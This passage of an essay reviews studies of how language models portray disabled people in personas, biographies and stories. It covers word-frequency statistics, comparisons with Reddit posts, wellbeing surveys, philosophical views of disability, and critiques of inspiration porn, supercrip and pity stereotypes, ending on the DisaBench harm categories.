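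The researchers then looked only at the words distinctive of each group. Of the emotions attached to these words, 39.05% were negative for disabled personas, compared with 20.76% for generic personas. The researchers take this as a sign that the models still associate disability with unpleasant feelings, despite the talk of pride and victory.

That may be true, but these figures are weak evidence for it, because the condition names from the prompts can distort this comparison too. Recalculating without those names would show how much of the gap remains. Some of it probably would, since "frustration" (3.37), "isolated" (3.62) and "struggle" did not come from the prompts. Wu and Ebling, who used VADER on whole biographies, found that the disability versions generally scored slightly higher than the originals in several categories, so adding a disability doesn't make every kind of text gloomier.

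### How strong is the evidence about work?

"Career" matches the finding most directly, but its score of 2.32 is only slightly above the threshold. It is one of 16 words that the paper groups under "Work and Career". GPT-4o-mini assigned each word to a theme without seeing the posts it came from, and the researchers then corrected the assignments by hand. The three highest-scoring words in the group are "wait", "status" and "relevant", none of which is clearly about work.

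"Status" almost certainly comes from the odd phrase "your status" in the generic prompts. "Wait" may well come from "can't wait", which suits an excited newcomer to social media. "Cant" is also on the complete list of words typical of generic personas.

That list also raises doubt about "profession", because it includes "insert" (8.20), "eg" (8.29), and run-together words such as "interestshobbies". These look like leftovers from fill-in-the-blank templates, such as "[insert profession, e.g. teacher]". If so, at least some of the generic personas had only a blank where a profession would go. That is still a difference between the two groups, but a smaller one than the label "Work and Career" suggests.

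Bombieri and colleagues left some of the best evidence for the finding out of their main table, because they dropped words that the emotion dictionary, EmoLex, doesn't link to an emotion. The dropped words typical of the generic personas include "work" (3.65), "project" (5.23), "deadlines" (2.95), "engineer" (2.49) and "software" (2.27). This case supports Monroe and colleagues' criticism of removing words from such lists before readers see them. To their credit, Bombieri and colleagues also print the complete lists, and the one for disabled personas does not include "work", "job" or "career".

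One of the two remaining statistical problems is the number of tests. Suppose the posts contain 4,000 different words and the two sets don't differ. At a threshold of 1.96, about 200 words would still look distinctive, roughly 100 for each set. A common correction for 4,000 tests would raise the threshold to about 4.4. "Project" would pass, but "work", "profession", "engineer" and "career" would not. The correction doesn't refute the finding, because several weak results pointing the same way are stronger evidence than any one of them, but the result for "career" is weak evidence by itself.

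The other problem is length. Disabled personas' posts averaged about 238 tokens and generic ones about 178, and the test compares shares of all words, not mentions per post. If both kinds of persona used "work" 320 times, or about once in every three or four posts, the simple version of the test above would give "work" a z-score of about 3.6 in favour of the generic personas, because the disabled personas' posts were longer. That is nearly the same as its actual score. A disabled persona who mentions her job as often as anyone else and then adds a paragraph about accessibility hasn't left out work. The published lists give only z-scores, so they don't show whether this happened, but the researchers have released the posts, so anyone could count how often each group mentions work.

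The better evidence about work comes from the comparison with Reddit. Real disabled people's posts used "job" more than those of the models' disabled personas did (z = 10.22), and also "work" (z = 7.38). "Quit", "boss", "coworkers", "unemployed" and "fired" were typical of the real posts too. The number of tests can't explain scores as high as 10.22, and neither can length, because the two sets contain nearly the same number of tokens. These posts suggest that a model isn't being realistic when it makes disabled personas talk less about work. Official figures show that disabled people are less likely than others to have a job, but people who are looking for a job, or have just lost one, still have plenty to say about jobs.

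Even this doesn't show that the models left out work because of the disability. "Job" is not among the words that distinguish the generic personas from the disabled ones, so the models may avoid the subject for everybody, writing about exciting projects rather than difficult bosses. The missing posts by nondisabled Reddit users would also help test this. The Reddit comparison shows that work is missing from the models' portrayals of disabled people, but the comparison with generic personas gives only modest support for disability as the reason.

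### How strong is the evidence about leisure?

For leisure, the comparison with generic personas is much more convincing. "Hiking" scored 8.58 in favour of the generic personas, "photography" 6.95, "book" 6.48 and "recipes" 5.69. All four would pass the stricter threshold. Length is also unlikely to explain these scores, because "hiking" would have to appear nearly 1,800 times in each set, or more than once in every post, for length alone to produce its score.

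The example posts show the same pattern. GPT-4o-mini's generic persona starts the day with espresso and a journal, hikes in a nature reserve and meets friends for lunch at a new café. Mixtral's generic persona, Marie, hikes in a forest, visits a museum and attends an online lecture on sustainable living. Neither persona mentions a job in the printed excerpt, which fits the weaker result for work.

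Some of the scores are probably inflated. The generic posts came from only six prompts, and the test counts every use of a word as separate evidence, so a model that often writes about one hobby can greatly raise the scores of related words. "Sourdough" scored 6.68, and "sourdoughfail", presumably a hashtag, is also on the list. A few dozen posts about bread would be enough to produce this result, which would then reflect one model's habits more than anything about nondisabled people.

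The disabled personas also have hobbies. Bombieri and colleagues compared them with Reddit users and found "art", "painting", "pottery", "yoga" and "baking" more typical of the models' posts. So the models gave disabled personas fewer leisure activities than generic personas, but more than real disabled people mention in disability forums. The next table shows both comparisons. Each cell gives a z-score and the kind of post it favours.

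| Word | Disabled personas compared with generic personas | Disabled personas compared with disabled Reddit users |
|---|---|---|
| job | not distinctive | Reddit users, 10.22 |
| work | generic personas, 3.65 | Reddit users, 7.38 |
| career | generic personas, 2.32 | Reddit users, 2.40 |
| project | generic personas, 5.23 | disabled personas, 3.13 |
| coffee | generic personas, 5.31 | disabled personas, 5.90 |
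| baking | generic personas, 4.14 | disabled personas, 2.96 |
| yoga | generic personas, 3.27 | disabled personas, 3.69 |

The right-hand column doesn't show how much time disabled people have for hobbies such as yoga, because the researchers kept only posts that mentioned the writer's disability, and someone who bakes will probably post about it in a baking forum. But the column does limit the claim about leisure. The models depicted disabled people as having some fun, though somewhat less than the people they described when the prompt said only "a person".

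### Does any label have this effect?

The prompts pose a more basic difficulty. In Marked Personas, Cheng and colleagues labeled the default groups too. They asked for a white man as explicitly as for an Asian woman, so both prompts gave the model a race and a gender to write about. Bombieri and colleagues compared "a person with blindness" with "a person", so their prompts differ both in whether they mention a disability and in whether they give the model any details about the person.

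Any detail about a persona might lead a model to write about that detail instead of hiking. A model told to imagine being "a person with a twin" would presumably write about the twin. Likewise, if an acting teacher says "You are a widow", most students will make the scene about loss because they assume the teacher mentioned it for a reason. One of the six activities also asked disabled personas directly for experiences related to their disability. Part of the gap in topics may therefore come from the model having something specific to write about, and not from any assumption that blind people don't hike.

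The Reddit posts partly answer this question. Their writers mention a disability in every post, usually in a forum devoted to it, yet they talk about their jobs far more than the models' disabled personas do. So a text can be explicitly about disability and still discuss work. But a forum request for advice differs from a cheerful introduction, and the Reddit posts provide no evidence about leisure.

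Wu and Ebling avoid the problem of the empty prompt because their biographies start with a nationality and an occupation, so they can't test whether a model would have given a disabled person a job unprompted. But their examples show what can happen to a job that is already there. When GPT turns an invented scholar, Nikita Patel, into a deaf woman, it keeps her sociology, philosophy, literary criticism and poetry, but describes all of it as "viewed through the unique lens of her experience as a deaf person". In the blind version, her literary criticism has "a sensitivity honed through her tactile engagement with braille". Her whole career is still there, but her disability now explains everything in it, a change that a count of work-related words wouldn't detect.

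Researchers could easily run a better test of the claim about work and leisure by adding two personas, "a person without a disability" and a person with an unrelated detail, such as having a twin. If posts for the persona with a twin also left out hiking, the effect would have little to do with disability. Researchers could also compare only the posts that answer the same request, such as the one to share the day's activities, and count how many mention a job or a hobby. This second step would need only the existing posts.

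## Lived hardship: what an accurate portrayal would be

Calling the models' posts unrealistic implies a standard of realism, which could be the average member of a group, the range of its members, or what one particular person would say. Meeting one of these standards doesn't guarantee meeting the others. Suppose five deaf people rate their lives at 3, 5, 7, 8 and 9 out of 10. A model that invents five deaf people who all rate their lives at 6.4 gets the average right but misses the range, because none of them is miserable or delighted. A model that invents people at 3, 5, 7, 8 and 9 gets both right. But if a user asks it to write as Dana, who gave the 9, and it writes as the person who gave the 3, it still portrays Dana inaccurately.

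What counts as an accurate portrayal depends on the use. Someone simulating a survey needs the model to reflect the range of answers disabled people would give, while a deaf man who wants help writing a post about his week needs it to sound like him.

### Reddit as a yardstick

*Shiny Stories* measures the models' posts against posts by disabled Reddit users, about half of which are negative. People are probably less likely to post on forums when content than when troubled, in which case the Reddit posts don't show how disabled people generally feel. A woman whose hearing aids work well has little reason to tell r/deaf about them, but she may well post if her insurer refuses to replace them. The study's word lists support this suspicion, since "problem" (z = 5.29), "advice" (4.50) and "vent" (2.78) were all more typical of the Reddit posts than of the models' posts. Bombieri and colleagues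 rightly point out that the forums describe themselves as places to share experiences or make friends, and not explicitly as places to complain, but a forum's description doesn't determine what its members post.

The depression forum can't explain the negative Reddit posts, just as it couldn't explain the signs of depression. Even if all its posts were negative, about 44% of the posts from the other five forums would be negative too, compared with less than 4% of any model's posts. Depression also accounts for a similar share of both sets, about 16% of the Reddit posts and 17% of the models' posts.

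The lack of a nondisabled comparison group is a more serious problem, and a random sample of nondisabled users' posts wouldn't solve it. The disabled writers were posting in forums about one part of their lives, often to ask for help. Posts by nondisabled people in forums about debt, divorce or looking for work would be a closer match. If half of those were also negative, the negativity in the Reddit results would have more to do with forums than with disability.

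Bombieri and colleagues therefore go too far when they conclude from these posts that disabled people are "living very negative experiences". The posts are good evidence that the models portray too narrow a range of experiences, but poor evidence of what disabled people's lives are like on average.

### The disability paradox

Surveys also reach people who aren't asking for help, and their results are more positive. For *The disability paradox* (1999), Albrecht and Devlieger interviewed 153 disabled people. Of those with moderate to serious disabilities, 54.3% said that their quality of life was good or excellent. They called this a paradox because most outside observers would consider such lives undesirable. Their explanation was that quality of life depends on a balance between body, mind and spirit, and on harmonious relationships with other people.

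A share of 54.3% is only a modest majority, but other studies also find that outsiders underestimate disabled people's quality of life. *Facts About Disability and 'Quality of Life'* (Gill, 1999) cites a study in which 86% of people with high-level quadriplegia (paralysis caused by an injury high in the spinal cord) rated their quality of life as average or better. Only 17% of emergency staff, who treat these injuries, thought they would say the same if they had such an injury. Gill's list comes from a campaign against assisted suicide and favours encouraging results, but the gap is still very large.

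*How Does Disability Affect Wellbeing?* (Hiller, 2023) reviews surveys that compare disabled people with others and concludes that disabled people in wealthy countries typically live good lives but have lower wellbeing on average than nondisabled people. In a large 1990 survey it describes, more than two-thirds of disabled people were satisfied with their lives, yet they were over four times as likely as nondisabled people to be dissatisfied. Satisfaction fell with severity, from 86% of people with slight disabilities to 49% of those with very severe ones.

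Acquiring a serious disability can lower a person's happiness for years. In a 1978 study, 29 people with spinal cord injuries rated their happiness at 2.96 out of 5 about a year after the accident, and recalled a level of 4.41 before it. Hiller traces the common belief that accident victims return to their old level of happiness within about two years to this study, which found no such recovery. The participants may have remembered being happier than they were, but later studies that tracked individuals over time also found lasting drops. In German data from 2007, people who acquired moderate to severe disabilities showed no recovery in life satisfaction over five years. A 2009 analysis found somewhat more adaptation, but people who had been severely disabled for at least four years still averaged only 4.16 on a scale from 1 to 7, just above the midpoint.

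A person can have a good life and still score below average, so the results are paradoxical only to someone who assumes that a serious disability must ruin a life. The title of Koch's 2000 reply to Albrecht and Devlieger, *The illusion of paradox*, makes a similar point. An Australian study, *An investigation of the longitudinal trajectory patterns of health-related quality of life*, summarises Koch's suggestion that social support, money, outlook and ways of coping could explain the high ratings.

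A large Swiss survey gives this suggestion some support. In *Explaining the disability paradox*, Fellinghauer, Reinhardt and colleagues (2012) analysed telephone interviews with 18,760 people to see which of their characteristics were still linked after controlling for the others. Impairments such as poor vision were linked to how healthy people felt only indirectly, through social support, marriage, age and paid work, and then through limits on daily activities. In the paper's example, Tim uses a wheelchair but can do what he wants because his wife helps him, whereas Bob is isolated and can't find work.

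The researchers say that the paradox "seems to dissolve" once these circumstances are considered. But they measured health ratings, not quality of life, and they counted tiredness and poor sleep as impairments, so over 70% of the sample had at least one. That makes the survey a weak guide to serious disability. They also questioned everyone only once, so they can't tell whether losing a job limits people's activities or results from those limits.

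Disabled people may use rating scales differently, with "good" meaning "good for someone like me", and this may explain part of the puzzle. *Residual Cognitive Capacities in Patients With Cognitive Motor Dissociation*, a paper on patients with severe brain injuries, considers this possibility but cites research suggesting that it can't be the main explanation. Healthy people also misjudge what being disabled would be like, because they think only about what would change and underestimate how far people adapt.

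*A Matter of Taste?* studies people with the paralysing disease ALS who live with a feeding tube. It argues that people asked about their quality of life name the good things they still experience rather than weighing good against bad, and that constant pain or fatigue matters because it prevents such experiences. If that is right, the surveys and the Reddit posts could both be accurate, since a man could honestly rate his life at 8 out of 10 and write a furious post about his wheelchair supplier the same evening.

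### Is disability a "mere difference"?

In *The Minority Body* (2016), the philosopher Elizabeth Barnes goes further than the surveys. She argues that a disability makes someone physically unusual but doesn't, "by itself or automatically", make that person worse off. This is the "mere-difference" view. The opposing "bad-difference" view holds that disability would be a bad thing even in a society that fully accommodated disabled people.

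Barnes accepts that disabled people may have worse lives in an ableist society, and that a disability can involve individual losses, as when a keen runner can no longer run. Barnes's view covers only physical disabilities, so it doesn't apply to depression, one of the conditions in *Shiny Stories*.

Hiller reconstructs one of the main arguments for the view. Everybody lacks countless useful abilities. Nobody can navigate by echo as well as a bat, for instance, and hardly anyone is sad about it. According to this argument, blindness means lacking one more ability, and it leaves many other ways to live well.

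Hiller objects that people don't experience their lives that way. They compare themselves with others, and they adapt imperfectly to what they feel they are missing. Hiller also argues that society's failures don't explain the whole gap in wellbeing. In the German data, satisfaction remained half a standard deviation (a common measure of how widely scores vary) below people's own earlier level, even after adjustment for employment and income. Some hardship comes from the condition itself, such as the disturbed sleep that multiple sclerosis causes.

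The German result is weaker evidence than it looks, because adjusting for jobs and income doesn't remove the effects of inaccessible buses, rude strangers or a long fight with an insurer. Hiller acknowledges that no large study has fully separated such effects from those of the disability itself. The sleep example is more convincing, but Barnes's reply to such cases is that even a painful disability need not leave someone with more pain overall.

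Two other philosophers, Stephen Campbell and Joseph Stramondo, doubt that anyone can generalise, because nobody knows how a disabled person's life would have gone without the disability. Hiller replies that large studies established that smoking causes cancer, even though some smokers never get it. This is a good reply about averages, but a chatbot can't infer from the average effect of blindness how a particular blind woman feels about being blind.

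Barnes and Hiller agree that many disabled people live good lives, so a model whose disabled personas were all miserable would be wrong on either view. They would disagree more about a persona who is having a bad day. Barnes's view directs attention to obstacles such as a broken lift, while Hiller's leaves more room for pain or fatigue that no one could have prevented.

### Work, income and leisure in official figures

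Some hardship doesn't depend on how people feel when a researcher calls. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *People with a Disability* (2026) gives these figures for the United States in 2025:

| Measure | Disabled people | Nondisabled people |
|---|---|---|
| Have a job, ages 16 to 64 | 38.1% | 74.8% |
| Have a job, age 65 and over | 7.8% | 22.8% |
| Unemployment rate | 8.3% | 4.1% |
| Work part time, among those with jobs | about 30% | about 17% |
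| Self-employed, among those with jobs | 9.1% | 5.9% |
| Bachelor's degree or higher, age 25 and over | about 24% | about 42% |

The unemployment rate understates the difference because it leaves out people who neither have a job nor are looking for one, including about three-quarters of disabled people. Age explains part of that, since half of disabled people are 65 or over, but the employment gap appears in every age group.

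The release has no income figures. According to the EU agency Eurofound (2018), disabled people in Europe consistently reported lower living standards than others in a 2011 survey. That evidence is old and gives no amounts, but like the American job figures, it suggests that disabled people are worse off.

Employment figures are weak evidence of how people spend their leisure. Someone without a job has more time outside paid work, but may spend it on medical appointments and benefit forms, or may not be able to afford a day out. The low employment rate among disabled people therefore doesn't justify describing disabled personas as hiking less often.

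### When an average becomes a stereotype

These figures make the results of *Mining Impersonification Bias in LLMs via Survey Filling* hard to interpret. In the questionnaire answers, disabled personas had less education, lower pay, shorter hours and lower life satisfaction than generic ones. Bombieri and Rospocher describe such differences as stereotypical, but official statistics show differences in the same direction for education, employment and hours, as do wellbeing surveys for life satisfaction. *Shiny Stories* criticises models for leaving economic hardship out of posts, so it would be odd to criticise them for including it in questionnaire answers.

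The models are easier to criticize for exaggerating real differences and lacking variety than for getting the direction of those differences wrong. Three of them gave every generic persona at least a bachelor's degree, while their disabled personas most often had some college education or an associate degree. Among real Americans, the gap in bachelor's degrees between disabled and nondisabled people is about 18 percentage points. If most of a model's disabled personas lack that degree, as seems to be the case, its gap is over 50 points, partly because it makes nondisabled people too successful.

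The models almost always made disabled personas female, but women make up only about 53% of disabled Americans aged 16 and over, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. A model that chooses the more likely sex every time leaves out men, who are nearly half of the group.

Gemma 3 may understate disabled people's satisfaction. Its disabled personas averaged 4.3 on a scale from 0 to 10, even though their prompt mentioned only "a disability", which could be mild. People with long-term severe disabilities averaged 4.16 on a scale from 1 to 7, which corresponds to about 5.3 on a scale from 0 to 10. The comparison is rough because the countries and questions differ.

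None of the 800 generic personas reported a disability on the forms. In the official figures, about 8% of Americans aged 16 to 64 have one, which would be about 66 out of 800. The expected number is somewhat lower, though still above zero, for these personas because they were all between 20 and 44.

Even for a model with perfect statistics, describing a group accurately would conflict with guessing accurately about its members. Suppose the model has to predict whether each disabled American of working age has a job. If it always answers no, it will be right 62% of the time, but it will describe a group in which nobody works and be wrong about the 6.6 million people who do. If it randomly answers yes 38% of the time, it will get the group's employment rate right, but only about 53% of its individual answers will be correct. Removing this conflict requires information about each person rather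 than more statistics about the group.

A true average becomes a stereotype when a model treats it as a fact about a particular person. A model can accurately write that disabled people are less likely to have a job, but it is stereotyping if it assumes that Maria, who has mentioned only that she is blind, is out of work. Continuing to assume this after she mentions her office is worse. A simulated survey, however, should include some unemployed disabled respondents, because leaving them out would hide a real disadvantage.

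An average can also mislead if a model presents it as inherent to disability. The share of disabled Americans with a job rose from 17.9% in 2020 to 22.7% in 2024, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *22.7 percent of people with a disability were employed in 2024* (2025). The job market changed over those four years while disability itself stayed the same. Divorce, which appeared only among disabled personas in the questionnaires, raises a similar problem. Bombieri and Rospocher note that some research has found higher rates of marital breakdown in households affected by disability, often because of money troubles or a lack of support. A form that records only "divorced" leaves out those causes, so a reader may well blame the disability.

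### Speaking as outsiders imagine

Averages are a poor measure of whether a persona sounds like a member of the group. In *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) tested this with 3,200 people in the United States. For each of 16 identities, including "a person with impaired vision", 100 members answered questions as themselves and 100 outsiders answered as they imagined a member would. Four models, including GPT-4, also answered as members.

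The researchers used six measures of similarity, based on wording, meaning and the overall view expressed. One question asked what it is like to be a person with impaired vision in American society. In 18 of 24 comparisons (six measures for each of four models), the models' answers were significantly closer to the outsiders' imitations than to what people with impaired vision wrote. The same was true in 27 of 48 comparisons for two political questions, on immigration and climate change.

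Answering a question on immigration as someone with impaired vision, GPT-4 explained that it could not fully see images of crowds at the border and relied on "the sounds, words, and feelings described to me". A blind voter is more likely to have views about visas or wages, but a sighted person asked to imitate one may think of blindness first. Wang and colleagues compare the result to studies that use blindfolded sighted people instead of blind participants, and they suspect it comes from the training text. People rarely state their identity when they write online, so a phrase such as "a blind person" often comes from someone else writing about blind people.

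One weakness of the vision result is that the category included colour-blind people as well as blind people, and colour-blind people may have little to say about their eyesight. If many participants were colour-blind, the models could look like outsiders simply because they wrote about blindness. The four models also date from 2023. The human insiders and outsiders often didn't differ significantly from each other, so a model's closer resemblance to one group may not always be meaningful.

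The same study found that the models' answers varied less than people's for nearly every identity and measure, which the researchers call flattening. They sorted answers into five categories, for example by how difficult each answer made life seem, and 100 answers from GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 typically covered only three. Raising the temperature, which makes the wording more random, didn't solve the problem, because GPT-4 began to write nonsense before its answers became as varied in meaning as people's. For Black personas, using a name such as Darnell Pierre instead of a racial label often brought the answers closer to those of real Black people. This won't work for disability because names don't reveal whether someone is disabled.

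Later work on other groups has found similar problems. Sommerauer, Rambelli and Caselli (2025), in *Simulating Identity, Propagating Bias*, conclude that persona prompts represent social groups poorly and can spread stereotypes in what sounds like the group's own voice. *Machine Bias* (2025) also found too little variety in models' answers to opinion polls, but the direction of the errors changed randomly from topic to topic. Such errors would fit GPT-4o-mini's mixed record on disability better than a single consistent prejudice would, since its posts were very cheerful but its questionnaire answers expressed less satisfaction.

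More recent work has also found this narrow range. *Large Language Models Substantially Compress Well-Being Dispersion* (2026) gave models profiles of real survey respondents, including age, country and income, and asked them to predict each person's life satisfaction. The predictions largely preserved the differences between richer and poorer people but were much less spread out than the real answers. The study wasn't about disability, but a model with the same tendency could get the average gap between disabled and nondisabled people roughly right and still rarely portray a disabled person as desperate or delighted with life.

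## Inspiration, exceptional ability and pity: when praise is a stereotype

A sighted person imagining a blind woman's life may pity her or admire her just for getting through the day. Many disabled people dislike both reactions and suspect that they come from the belief that her life must be awful. But disabled people also win races, write good books and feel proud of who they are, so anyone who criticises a chatbot's praise has to explain how it differs from praise that anybody might earn.

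### Inspiration porn

The best-known account comes from the 2014 talk *I'm not your inspiration, thank you very much* by the Australian comedian and activist Stella Young. Young describes pictures that circulate on social media, such as one of a girl with no hands drawing with a pencil in her mouth, and captions such as "Your excuse is invalid". She calls them inspiration porn because they objectify disabled people for the benefit of nondisabled viewers, who can feel lucky by comparison or ashamed of not exercising.

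Young also complains about low expectations. When she was 15, someone in her town wanted to nominate her for a community achievement award, and her parents pointed out that she hadn't achieved anything. She went to school, worked in her mother's hairdressing salon and watched a lot of television. She says none of this would count as an achievement "if you took disability out of the equation". One can test other praise the same way, by describing what the person did without mentioning the disability and seeing whether the praise still makes sense.

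A case can fit one of these complaints without the other. The award nomination was condescending, but it wasn't obviously for anyone else's benefit. The reverse is true of some pictures of athletes. crippledscholar's *Inspiration Porn is Not Progress, It’s a New Kind of Oppression* (2015) separates pictures of disabled people doing everyday things from those of disabled people doing something noteworthy, such as becoming highly skilled athletes. The athlete passes Young's test, but someone who adds a caption about invalid excuses is still using her to scold the viewer.

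Some scholars tie inspiration porn more closely to the body. They say it usually presents an impairment as a conspicuous physical deficit that the person has to overcome through a feat of strength or skill. This account fits photographs of runners better than it fits a chatbot's post about living with depression, so Young's broader account is more useful for text.

The journalist Josephine Fairley has defended inspiring images as progress because they put a positive spin on a subject that people have mostly seen negatively. crippledscholar replies that positivity is not the same as progress. That is true, but it doesn't show that the images do harm, and whether they change anyone's attitudes is an empirical question.

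### The supercrip

"Crip" is an old insult that some disabled people, including Young, have adopted for themselves. A "supercrip" is a disabled character who makes up for a disability through extraordinary effort or talent. *Decoding Implicit Bias* (Anglesey, 2020) traces the figure to a myth that disabled people must overcome their disabilities, or compensate with special skills, before others will see them as good or productive.

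The disability studies scholar Sami Schalk objects that the term covers too many kinds of story, and proposes treating it as a collection of types. Knowt's *Reevaluating the Supercrip*, a set of study notes on Schalk's article, lists three:

- The **regular** supercrip does something mundane, such as playing a sport, that others find extraordinary because of the disability.
- The **glorified** supercrip does something exceptional, such as climbing a mountain.
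- The **superpowered** supercrip has abilities connected with the disability, like a blind detective in a comic who can hear a suspect's heartbeat.

The notes also list techniques that these stories share, including superlatives, comparisons with nondisabled people, the suppression of negative emotions and a focus on personal triumph instead of social change. The models' posts in *Shiny Stories* partly fit this description. Their disabled personas were determined and seldom unhappy, but they also called for a more inclusive world.

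"Supercrip" describes a kind of character, while "inspiration porn" also concerns the portrayal's purpose. A disabled novelist could write about a blind detective with superb hearing to entertain blind readers. The detective would be a supercrip, but the novel wouldn't be inspiration porn in Young's sense.

### Pity

Pity is sorrow for someone who seems worse off, and it may be sincere. Young thinks it often underlies the admiration too, because someone looking at an inspiring picture is thinking that life could be worse: "I could be that person." In Disability Gateway's *Disability and young people* (2025), an Australian publication, young people listed pity, dependence and helplessness among the negative attitudes towards disability.

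*Investigating Disability Representations in Text-to-Image Models* (Tian, Fan and colleagues, 2026) summarises psychological research on a related stereotype, in which people generally saw disabled people as warm but not very competent. This view goes with protectiveness and low status. Much of the research concerned wheelchair users. People tend to see those with psychotic conditions as hostile as well as incompetent, so pity isn't the usual reaction to every disability.

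Pity is easy to miss in a text because it can sound like a compliment. "Everyone in the office adores sweet, gentle Tom" contains only pleasant words, but it is patronizing if Tom is disabled and the same writer describes his colleagues by what they are good at.

### Three hard cases

A newspaper's praise for a Paralympian who wins gold passes Young's test because her years of training and her victory over rivals would be impressive even without her disability, although she couldn't have entered the race without it. Kelly makes a similar distinction in *Why is inspiration porn entrenched in our attitudes towards disability?*, published by Disability Rights UK. Kelly accepts that people can be inspiring when they complete a physical challenge through hard work and discipline, but objects to treating disabled people as inspirational simply for living with a disability.

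Praise that athletes have earned can still be misused. The British broadcaster Channel 4 advertised the 2016 Paralympics with "We're the Superhumans", which set disabled people's feats to a song with the line "Yes I can". Critics complained that it presented disability as a problem that the right attitude could solve. As Young points out, a positive attitude doesn't turn stairs into a ramp, so it doesn't help a wheelchair user who can't get into the sports centre.

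The second case is a blind teacher whom a pupil calls inspiring. Young had a similar experience while training as a teacher. She had been talking to a class about defamation law for 20 minutes when a boy asked when she would start her speech. The wheelchair users he had seen at school had come to give motivational talks, and he assumed she had too.

Pupils also call sighted teachers inspiring, so the word alone doesn't show that a pupil is stereotyping a blind teacher. If he means that she made defamation law interesting, she has earned the compliment. If he means that it's amazing to see a blind person teach at all, he is treating her as a regular supercrip. One can ask a pupil which he means, and test a chatbot by asking it to describe a sighted teacher with the same record and checking whether it still uses the word "inspiring".

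Young's test is too strict for some cases, though. In Overland's *Stella Young a support workers thanks* (2014), a support worker agrees with Young that doing your best in the body you have isn't brave, but thinks it is brave to want to leave the house in a wheelchair that causes excruciating pain. Under the test, this praise would fail, because without the disability the person is just going out. That seems wrong, because most people would admire a nondisabled man who went to work with broken ribs.

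A fairer test would replace the disability with an equally difficult obstacle instead of removing it. Suppose the blind teacher's college never supplied textbooks in a form she could read, and she qualified anyway. A sighted student who qualified without textbooks would deserve admiration, so the teacher does too. Young could accept this, since she says disabled people do overcome things, but not the things others imagine. Anyone praising the teacher then has to mention the missing textbooks, which also makes clear that the college was at fault.

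In the third case, an autistic man calls autism one of his strengths. He is describing his own life, without claiming that other autistic people share the strength or that anyone should feel inspired. The young people in the Disability Gateway publication counted strength, resilience and pride among the positive attitudes to disability, so a critic who objected to every mention of resilience would be correcting some of the people they mean to defend.

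A model can give an autistic persona the same words, as Gemini did for one persona in *Shiny Stories*, but they don't express a real person's pride. The model had little more than the word "autism" to work from, so it attributed the talent to the persona because the persona was autistic, which is a positive stereotype. But if a real autistic user told a chatbot that autism helped him at work and asked for help with a post about it, the chatbot would be wrong to tone down his pride.

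### Biographies and the word "despite"

Wu and Ebling's rewritten biographies show how a model can turn an ordinary career into a supercrip story. The short biographies came from Wikipedia, with the names changed, so the people in them had occupations and achievements before any disability was mentioned.

The word "despite", which is typical of the new versions, presents what follows as surprising. "Despite being deaf, she became a respected critic" suggests that deaf people don't usually make good critics, and it detracts from her criticism. Wu and Ebling conclude that readers could find this patronising.

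"Despite" doesn't always present disability as the obstacle. In "Despite a library with no braille books, she finished her doctorate," the obstacle is the library. A list of typical words can't distinguish these two uses, and "barriers" and "accessibility" were also typical of the rewritten biographies. The printed examples mention "challenges" without specifying what they were.

Other typical words fit the supercrip stereotype more closely. GPT-3.5's list for deaf people includes "defied" and "expectations", and GPT-4o-mini's list for blind people includes "heightened", "sense" and "transcend", which hint at the superpowered type. In GPT-4o-mini's biographies, "determination" and "overcoming" were typical for all four other kinds of disability but not for mental illness, whose list includes "struggles", "support" and "therapeutic".

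The evidence has two weaknesses. Wu and Ebling judged the tone themselves and didn't ask disabled readers. Their request also called the disability "an important detail", so any writer following it would have emphasized the disability. Here too, repeating the request with an unrelated detail, such as a childhood on a farm, would be a useful control.

### What disabled people said about a chatbot's stories

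For *I wouldn’t say offensive but*, Gadiraju, Kane and colleagues (2023) recruited 56 disabled adults for 19 online focus groups, most with three participants, and had them talk to a chatbot based on LaMDA, an early conversational model from Google. Each group started with three of six requests, which were for stories about a person with disabilities completing a task, using assistive technology, spending time with friends, finding their way somewhere, doing their job or going on an adventure. The participants then asked their own questions.

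Participants rarely called the model's answers offensive or toxic. They more often said that an answer wasn't offensive but was something else, such as unconstructive. In a follow-up survey, they suggested 33 other terms for judging the answers, including "assumptive" and "dehumanizing". Low expectations may partly explain their mildness. "It's AI, you know?" said one participant. People might have been less forgiving of a newspaper that printed the same stories.

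Many of the stories had a nondisabled saviour. In one, a man in a wheelchair can't cross the street because there is no ramp, so a little girl carries him across. In others, friends lift a character out of a wheelchair so the character can join in. The helpers were often strangers with no relevant skill, and they seldom asked first. One participant recalled people in grocery stores pushing his wheelchair out of their way without his consent.

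The participants called such rescues inspiration porn, which is a broader use of the term than Young's definition, since the helper is held up as admirable rather than the disabled person. Stimpunks' *Inspiration porn. What’s that?* uses the term just as broadly, for "overcomer, supercrip, and saintly helper stories". The broad use makes sense if the objection is to stories that gratify nondisabled people, because stories of rescue gratify them at least as much as stories of triumph do.

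Models have been criticized for leaving work and leisure out of disabled people's lives, but here the researchers asked directly for stories about jobs and adventures. The chatbot often made disabled workers the best at their jobs, with little explanation of how they got so good. In some stories, magical beings removed a character's disability so that the character could be happy and go on adventures. In another, a man with no legs gets tired of people laughing at him, becomes a hit comedian and buys two new legs. So a model can include work and leisure and still present a disabled person's job as extraordinary and adventure as a reward for being cured.

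The participants accepted negative stories that were realistic and didn't make disability the cause of a tragedy, though many preferred positive ones. They objected to extravagant praise partly for practical reasons. One participant said that it "forces you to have to do things that are extraordinary", while nobody notices how much work an ordinary day can take.

Gadiraju and colleagues didn't set out to measure how often these patterns occurred, and they collected no stories about nondisabled characters for comparison. An early chatbot may well have made every character the best at their job, disabled or not. The moderator also asked whether the answers made assumptions or could seem harmful, which encourages criticism. The sad stories in particular may not be typical of newer models, whose disabled personas are mostly cheerful. The study is better evidence of what disabled people object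 to, which is less likely to have changed with the software.

### DisaBench and the disagreement over pity

For DisaBench, Kim and colleagues involved disabled people in defining harm before measuring it. They held five workshops with more than 100 disabled people, then refined the list of harms in five working sessions, where disabled contributors could in effect veto a category. The table shows the twelve kinds of harm and the number of prompts for each.

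| Kind of harm | What it covers | Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Physical harm | advice that is unsafe for someone with the stated disability | 10 |
| Lost opportunities | discouraging people from seeking accommodations or asserting rights | 16 |
| Identity | encouraging people to hide a disability | 23 |
| Dehumanization | reducing people to objects or burdens | 16 |
| Stereotyping and mocking | reinforcing stereotypes | 32 |
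| Erasure | ignoring a disability where it matters | 10 |
| Quality of service | giving worse answers once a user mentions a disability | 12 |
| Pity and glorification | presenting disability through pity or excessive praise | 11 |
| Neurodiversity and learning | amplifying patterns that harm the user | 10 |
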